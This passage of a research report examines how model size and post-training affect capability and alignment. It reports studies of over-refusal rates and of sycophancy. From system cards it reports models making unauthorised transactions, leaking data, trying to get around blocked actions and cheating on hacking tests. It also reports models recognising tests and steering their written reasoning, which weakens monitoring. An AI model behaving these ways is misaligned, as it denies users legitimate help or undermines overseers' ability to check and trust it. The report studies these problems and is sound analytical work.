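| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised the model's average accuracy from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also made it much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy to 32.5%, lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions.

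Results on two other 32-billion-parameter models were less consistent. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. The data had come from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that familiar-looking data does less damage. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points without becoming any safer.

This experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but weak evidence about commercial models. The fine-tuning data contained only harmful questions, with no mathematics or science to maintain those skills. DeepSeek, by contrast, said it trained its R1 model with a later stage of reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning.

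*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that unfamiliar data causes the damage, using s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same series. Before training, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words. They kept the original text when a rewrite ran too long or commented on the instructions.

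Training on the original DirectRefusal data reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original data. Rewriting helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%. Across the experiments, the further the training data moved a model from its original way of writing, the more reasoning ability the model lost. This supports Anthropic's suggestion that feedback gathered from 52-billion-parameter models suited models of that size.

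Both papers also trained s1.1 models on DirectRefusal with similar settings, which allows a rough comparison by size. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 81.4% to 10.2% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 91.6% to 48.8%. On GPQA the smaller model lost fewer points, but it ended at 25.8%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it could hardly have fallen further. The smaller model apparently lost more capability overall, but Xie and colleagues limited answers to 5,000 tokens and graded them differently, which may account for some of the gap.

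### How far the remedies go

The method in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trains a model on safety and reasoning at the same time and corrects the two whenever they pull in opposite directions. At each step, the software calculates one adjustment to the parameters for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the adjustments conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

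g_s′ = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r.

The term ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ multiplies the two adjustments parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A negative total means they conflict. For example, in a model with only two parameters, the reasoning adjustment might be (1, 0) and the safety adjustment (−1, 2). The total is −1, so the formula changes the safety adjustment to (0, 2). This keeps the safety change to the second parameter but no longer undoes the reasoning change to the first. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

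Sun and colleagues compared their method with others on three sizes of DeepSeek's open reasoning models. The table shows the change in average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. GRPO here is ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score, and TARS is another reinforcement learning method for safety.

| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
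| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

All four methods made the models much safer. The capability losses don't shrink consistently as model size increases from left to right in the table. STAR-1's loss grows, and the other three methods have their largest losses at 7 billion parameters. Some of this variation is noise, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and a single one changes the average by about 0.7 points, which is SAVeR²'s entire loss at 7 billion parameters. The table also covers little of the range above 10 billion parameters, where Anthropic found gains. SAVeR² still reduced the general knowledge score (MMLU) of a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 86.6 to 85.3.

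Averages can hide a loss that matters to particular users. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while its knowledge score rose. Removing the correction for conflicts lowered the programming score only slightly, to 32.5, while removing the ordinary reasoning data lowered it to 30.1. The reasoning data therefore seems to have done at least as much as the correction to limit the loss. Pretraining text played a similar role in InstructGPT.

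A simpler remedy is to change less of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that this made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with little loss of reasoning at any of three sizes. A 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on coding, an 8-billion one did slightly worse on AIME math problems, and a 7-billion one improved. Merging a model's parameters from before and after alignment also helps, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing remedies still leave a slight loss of capability.

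Developers can also start alignment work during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data to the training data to encourage aligned behaviour, with a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method needs no new algorithm, so it is easy to fit into developers' existing process, which makes them more likely to adopt it.

Another way to measure the cost is by the effort that alignment takes. Canale models the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as

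B(N) = a × N^α,

where N is the model's size and a is a constant. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model does. Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. By these estimates, a model ten times larger needs about 0.9 times the compute for the first task and three times for the second. The estimates rose towards 1 among the larger models, however, and Canale makes no claim about leading commercial ones.

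These results show that a large model can be aligned with no measurable loss of capability, and so can a small one if its developer chooses the data and method well. Poor training harms models of either size. The results therefore don't support a general rule that alignment reduces capability only in small models.

### When models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The false refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model refuses. It should be read alongside a safety score, because a model that answers everything, including harmful requests, has a false refusal rate of zero. Sun and colleagues measured both for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after different kinds of safety training, averaging over three sets of harmless requests and two sets of harmful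 ones.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², without harmless look-alikes | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless look-alikes | 22% | 96% |

No method did best on both safety and false refusals. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data more than halved SAVeR²'s false refusals and lowered its safety score by only three points. The training rewarded the model for recognising that a request was harmless and then answering it well. These results suggest that much over-refusal comes from training data that shows a model when to refuse but seldom when not to.

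Anthropic's researchers had run into this problem in 2022, when their models became hard to provoke into harmful replies but not very helpful. A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on almost any harmful request, so it is much easier to learn than a helpful answer. They had also asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies, which showed the models what to avoid but not what a good response would be. They partly fixed this by using more requests for ordinary help in training, and suggested that future crowdworkers pick the best reply instead. An ideal assistant would explain the problem with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

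The effect of false refusals depends on what a person asks. The test requests are deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses 22% of them will refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests. If 1% of someone's requests resemble those in the tests, the model will wrongly refuse about one request in 450, which the person will hardly notice. A security researcher, half of whose requests may look suspicious, will have about one in nine wrongly refused and may reasonably choose a less cautious model. These rates come from research versions of one open model. Commercial assistants are trained differently, so their rates may be quite different.

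Some indirect evidence suggests that smaller models may refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic trained preference models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, then gave harmlessness ten times as much weight. This reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. But preference models score answers rather than write them, and Sun and colleagues report false refusals for only one model size, so neither experiment shows that a small assistant refuses more harmless requests than a large one with the same training.

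### Filters and restricted releases

Training a model to be helpful also makes it more useful to people with bad intentions. When prompted for ways to steal from a grocery store, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model offered tips, while GPT-3 only produced more questions. Anthropic likewise found that it was far easier to get harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful than from those also trained to be harmless. Developers of more capable models therefore add safeguards outside the model.

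One safeguard is a filter that checks requests before the model answers them. Anthropic's researchers built an experimental filter that used the model's internal activity as it read a request to measure how much the request differed from ordinary requests for help. After seeing ten harmful examples, the filter ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 94% of the time. A version using a 13-million-parameter model did so 86% of the time, so a small model can do part of the filtering for a large one.

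When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops are legitimate. Suppose 100 requests in every 100,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also stop 999 harmless requests, about eleven for each harmful one it catches. A developer can reduce the effect on users by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, so that people still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

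In 2026, companies and the US government also restricted access to entire models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June the two companies, which develop two of the most capable model families, limited or withdrew new models because of concern about cyberattacks. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. An executive order then set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

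Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and took both offline within days to comply with a government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos, was still unavailable, so ordinary customers had to use older or competing models.

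OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June only to customers the administration had approved. It called the restriction temporary, and the GPT-5.6 family became available to other customers in July. In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

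OpenAI said in Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) that its Sol model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But combining Sol with other tools might create unforeseen risks, so OpenAI paired the large increase in capability with stronger safeguards and a gradual release. The company still objected to the government's role, saying that such an approval process should not become "the long-term default".

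Some of the strongest objections came from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If that is right, the restriction deprived defenders of a useful tool while attackers could use other models. Stamos works for an AI security company and was judging one model, so the argument doesn't settle whether restrictions on Mythos or Argon were justified.

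Unlike lost ability, this cost clearly falls on the most capable models, although developers have not disclosed how large those models are. It also depends on which other models are available. Judging by the GPT-5.6 family's test results, someone who had to use Luna instead of Sol would lose little on most coding tasks but a lot when searching very long documents.

Restricting a model mostly benefits people other than the excluded users, such as patients of a hospital whose systems an attacker might have broken into. A customer who loses access for a month may be worse off even if the restriction is wise, so customers' complaints can't show whether the restriction was wise. A better test would be whether the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and whether defenders use the delay to fix the flaws it can find.

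## Does misbehaviour grow or shrink as models get larger?

Size can affect alignment as well as capability. A larger model may be better at working out what a user wants, but it may also be better at learning human errors, guessing what a user would like to hear and finding ways around a restriction. In early experiments, some kinds of misbehaviour grew with size. Several of those trends later reversed, and in current commercial model families the most capable model is sometimes, but not always, the best behaved.

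### Base models that learned human errors

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote the questions about common misconceptions on which InstructGPT was later tested. They put them to several families of models, including four sizes of GPT-3. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the answers changed with size:

- 350 million parameters: you smash a mirror.
- 1.3 billion: a mirror is glass that reflects light, and after smashing it you can't see anything.
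- 6.7 billion: it will shatter into a million pieces.
- 175 billion: you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a base model produces false statements. The first is that it has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. A better predictor of text should make fewer such mistakes. The second is that the training text contains false statements that people often make, and a better predictor gives these a higher probability. The researchers call the resulting statements imitative falsehoods, and expected larger models to produce more of them.

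The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The most truthful model overall was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It avoided false statements on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet.

Part of the small models' advantage came from saying very little. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and so did the smallest model's remark about the mirror. Larger models gave more informative answers, but they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score by being vague. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J was 12% less truthful on that version than the 125-million-parameter model, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

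The way the researchers chose questions also lowered the largest GPT-3's score. They tested their early questions on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. The 437 that remained are among the final 817 questions. This exaggerates the gap between that model and smaller versions of GPT-3, but it is a weaker explanation for the trend in other model families. The form of the questions doesn't explain the trend, because larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax.

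TruthfulQA is therefore good evidence that imitating web text can make a larger model less truthful about popular misconceptions. It is weaker evidence about models that have had further training. Training on human feedback made the larger InstructGPT models more truthful than GPT-3.

### Trends that reversed at greater size

Researchers held a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find out how common it was for larger models to do worse on a task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions. The researchers tested these on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that entrants could not have tuned their tasks to. Eleven tasks won a third prize, and none met the criteria for first or second. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

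McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- Memory overrides the instructions. When the prompt asked for an exact copy of a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models corrected the word more often.
- The model imitates bad reasoning in its training data. One task required the model to infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false".
- An easier task hides the real one. In one set of questions, the entrants had inserted "not", which reverses the right answer.
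- The worked examples mislead. In a task about whether a bet was worth making, every good bet in the examples had paid off, but the one in the final question had not.

"Larger" in this study means trained with more compute, whether through more parameters or more data.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout.

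They suggest, but did not test this directly, that medium-sized models master the easier task and only large ones learn to ignore it. For example, suppose each question containing "not" has two options. A small model that hasn't learned the facts scores about 50%. A medium model that has learned 90% of the facts but answers as if the "not" were absent scores 10%. A large model that has learned the same facts and takes the "not" into account scores 90%.

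The actual recovery was less impressive. PaLM's best result on those questions was near chance, and on several tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt helped more, and none of the four remaining tasks then showed a steady decline. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, models with at least 8 billion parameters improved on almost every task.

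Current models routinely reason before answering, so we can probably infer little about them from the original curves. The reversals also show that a trend measured on small models can reverse in larger ones. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did in the contest on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input.

### Larger models that agreed with the user more

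In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models also flattered users more, by repeating their opinions back to them. This held for Anthropic's models up to 52 billion parameters, including those trained with RLHF. RLHF did not reduce the flattery and sometimes increased it.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on PaLM with 1,000 questions each on politics, philosophy and language research. In each prompt, a user gave some personal details and an opinion, then asked for the model's view. The questions had no correct answer, and when the user's opinion was left out, the models did not particularly favour the answer that matched it.

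Scaling the model from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and scaling it to 540 billion raised agreement by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, without reinforcement learning, raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, almost as much as making the model 67 times larger.

The researchers have no clear explanation for the effect of size, but they suggest that larger models may simply be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. If so, smaller models agree with the user less often because they are worse at working out what would please the user, not because they are more independent.

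The tuned models also agreed with statements they had rejected before. Wei and colleagues asked the models about 2,500 wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these when the user gave no opinion. When the user claimed to believe the sum, every model tended to agree.

A short round of extra training largely fixed this. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, and removed any claim that the model couldn't already judge correctly. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. The larger models, which had flattered users more, then rejected almost every wrong sum whatever the user believed. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began agreeing with every wrong sum, probably because it had only been guessing which claims were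 true.

On questions of opinion, the same training reduced agreement by only 4.7% to 10.0%. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little flattery of this kind, so even in 2023 the trend did not apply to every commercial model. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that a change in training could bring flattery back without any announced change in size.

### Fewer refusals to answer, more wrong answers

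A model that doesn't know something can say so or give a wrong answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examines how this behaviour varied across 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The researchers tested the models on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and reformatting information. They phrased each question in 15 ways and sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They also had people estimate how hard the questions were.

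Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. But tuned models also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. An invented example shows how both can happen:

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Incorrect share of all answers that aren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Newer | 60% | 5% | 35% | 88% |

Which model is more useful depends on how harmful errors are. If a correct answer earns one point and an avoidant answer earns zero, the newer model is better as long as a wrong answer loses less than two points. Someone brainstorming would choose the newer model, but someone checking drug doses might not.

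The models also failed on easy questions, so a user can't rely on a model just because a question looks simple. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, and this was reasonably unlikely only for easy additions and many of the anagrams.

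Size and tuning both contributed to wrong answers in a comparison of nine base models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers than their base models. Among the base models alone, wrong answers became considerably more common as size increased.

However, the label "avoidant" makes the base models sound more cautious than they were. Much of their avoidance was text that couldn't be read as an answer, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that tuned models more often explained that they didn't know. Replacing irrelevant text with a wrong answer makes a model more misleading, but it doesn't show that the model has become less cautious.

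Another criticism is that the models and prompts are out of date. The newest models in the study came out in 2023. The researchers excluded models that use outside tools or reason at length, gave the models no standing instructions, and did not know how often real users phrase requests in the ways they tested. A current assistant can run a program to add two long numbers, so one of the five tasks is no longer a serious test.

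An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that a study like this has to fix its list of models in advance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also responded with dozens of examples of similar failures in later models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These show that the problem had not disappeared by late 2024, but not how common it was or whether it still grew with size. The researchers suspect that the problem arose partly because developers chose to train models to avoid sounding evasive or uncertain. Developers could instead reward models for admitting ignorance.

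### Do large models fail consistently or at random?

The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

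Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass ten tests, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. One model always fails the same two tests. Its average error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other fails each test 20% of the time at random. Its average result on each test is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. Its total error is also 0.2, but variance makes up 80% of it, so its incoherence is 0.8.

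Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

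The result was clearer in an artificial task, where the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as the total amount of random error falls. If a larger model reduces its error from 0.4 to 0.1 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%, its variance still falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The remaining errors are also easier to reduce when a task allows several attempts, because averaging the answers reduces variance but not bias. Averaging doesn't help when an agent has already taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

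Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were all less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. When a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

The paper concludes that failures of advanced models on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because most of the tasks had a known right answer and the training goals were not seriously flawed. The researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. The experiments on o3 described earlier, in which later versions increasingly sided with their grader, suggest how that might happen.

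### Small and large models from the same company

Developers publish reports on their models' safety and abilities, called system cards, and some compare several models from one family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most useful figures. OpenAI does not disclose parameter counts, so the table orders the GPT-5.6 models by price. GPT-6 Astra belongs to the next generation. Lower figures are better.

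| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome in office tasks | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaks of private data | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with rules on when to ask the user | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get around a blocked action | 4.3% | – | 7.3% | 0% |
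| Attempts to cheat on very hard hacking tasks | 19.7% | – | 59.6% | 0% |

The first four rows come from tests in realistic office software, with tasks designed to tempt a model into mistakes. In the fifth test, another model has just rejected an action as unsafe. In the last test, OpenAI hid a second answer in the surrounding test system, where a model could get it only by attacking something outside its assignment. These rates are much higher than OpenAI would expect in normal use.

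Within the GPT-5.6 family, misbehaviour neither rises nor falls steadily with price. Terra, the middle model, did best on the office tasks. Sol, the most expensive, was three times as likely as Luna, the cheapest, to try to cheat on the hacking tasks. Written rules about when to ask for approval more than halved misaligned outcomes for all three models, a bigger effect than switching between them.

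Misbehaviour fell much more from GPT-5.6 to the next generation than in any step between GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, like Astra, did not try to cheat on the hacking tasks. When the search tool wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes throughout training, from what went into the pretraining data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning.

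Misbehaviour doesn't consistently rise or fall with size among the GPT-6 models either. In one test, the models could find a message board containing improper instructions. Of the runs in which a model found the board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% but never carried out the improper action. GPT-6 Sol tried in 26% and carried it out in 11%. Luna did neither.

Larger models may also be better at recognising tests, which makes good results harder to interpret. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of cases, compared with 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol. Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. When told to follow a rule about how to think, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases at a given length of reasoning, compared with 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour may therefore learn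 less from the more capable model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the larger models in that family were generally better at finishing complex tasks without overwriting a user's data. This result depends on ability as well as care. The GPT-5.6 models also went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

Anthropic's comparisons are also mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, though it flattered users and invented facts less than Sonnet 4.6. But the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest class of model, compared favourably on many measures with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was the newest of the three, so better training may have outweighed its smaller size.

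The more capable models did better on one measure of honesty. *Section 4b*, part of a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that when judging conversations, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 gave hardly any extra credit to those they were told came from Claude, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed measurable favouritism.

### Size, reinforcement learning or opportunity?

When a larger model behaves worse, the cause may be its size, more reinforcement learning, or being given harder tasks and more access.

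The clearest evidence that size can make some behaviour worse comes from base models. TruthfulQA and the PaLM flattery tests gave every size the same questions, and the base models had received no reinforcement learning. Larger models usually use more training compute, however, which may explain some of the difference. Later training corrected much of the misbehaviour.

The changes that Zhou and colleagues found don't require reinforcement learning. The tuned BLOOM models had only been fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can cause a different problem comes from o3, whose later versions sided more with the grader. Size can't explain that change, but we would need to compare models of different sizes to learn whether larger ones respond more strongly to the same training.

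A model that misbehaves less often can still cause more harm if people give it more to do. Suppose a new model misbehaves on one task in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, but people trust it with ten times as many tasks. The number of incidents doubles, and each may do more damage if the model has access to more important systems. *Section 4a*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that for this kind of reason Anthropic considered the model both its best aligned so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's later assessment that the risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

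GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than Luna on the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. Sol's greater ability might explain part of it. About 89% of Sol's attempts to reach the hidden answer succeeded, compared with about half of Luna's, so Luna may also have noticed fewer chances to try. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size or how much reinforcement learning each received, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. Doing so would require models of several known sizes, all trained with the same reinforcement learning and tested on the same tasks at several points during training.

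## Is better post-training still worth more than a larger pretrained model?

In 2025 OpenAI released two models that came close to repeating the InstructGPT comparison. GPT-4.5, released in February, used an unusually large pretraining run. GPT-5, released in August, did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less computation. Better post-training was again worth more than extra pretraining. The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how large its models are.

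### GPT-4.5 and its successor

*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the model's developers at OpenAI, quotes their convention that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so a half step would be about tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt to build GPT-5.

OpenAI charged API customers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. The prices suggest that GPT-4.5 was much larger, but OpenAI disclosed neither model's parameter count. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4.5 did worse on hard mathematics and science questions than o3-mini, a far cheaper model that reasons before it answers. In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5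 from the API in July and recommended GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

Each earlier whole-number version of GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern, and Epoch AI estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole because it ran more experiments.

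The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which had one of the larger training runs, did not clearly beat the best models from competing companies.

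### What better methods saved

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5 to a change in post-training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made more post-training productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

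| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance, newer methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total cost falls by a factor of about nine. Post-training costs $2 million in both rows, so the whole saving comes from spending that money better.

The same reasoning explains why developers then increased their post-training budgets. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For the model in the second row, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, and tripling pretraining another $40 million. This difference in cost could not last long. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $20 million in four months, and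 tripling it then costs as much as tripling pretraining.

The factor of ten is rough. Epoch AI derived it from limited data and warns that it varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are even less certain, since a footnote to the same article puts GPT-4.5's training cost slightly below the roughly $500 million spent on xAI's Grok 4. If pretraining cost $400 million, a tenfold cut would save $360 million instead of $180 million, but the ratio would stay the same.

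The estimate also leaves out the cost of inventing and testing the new methods. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That increase is many times the saving in the table, although it also paid for much other work, and OpenAI can reuse the methods on later models. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

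OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the computing power. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt a great many tasks, and a larger model needs more computing power for each attempt and for the experiments to find settings that work. OpenAI also needed more good training problems, which take time to design. It was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were consistently ahead in coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

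According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could improve a smaller model sooner. This is consistent with the experiments in which models of different sizes got the same training and the larger one usually did better. A fully post-trained GPT-4.5 might have outperformed GPT-5, but OpenAI never released one.

### Equal pretraining, unequal capability

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a more direct comparison. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such losses in shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's losses, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not measure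 what models learn in reinforcement learning.

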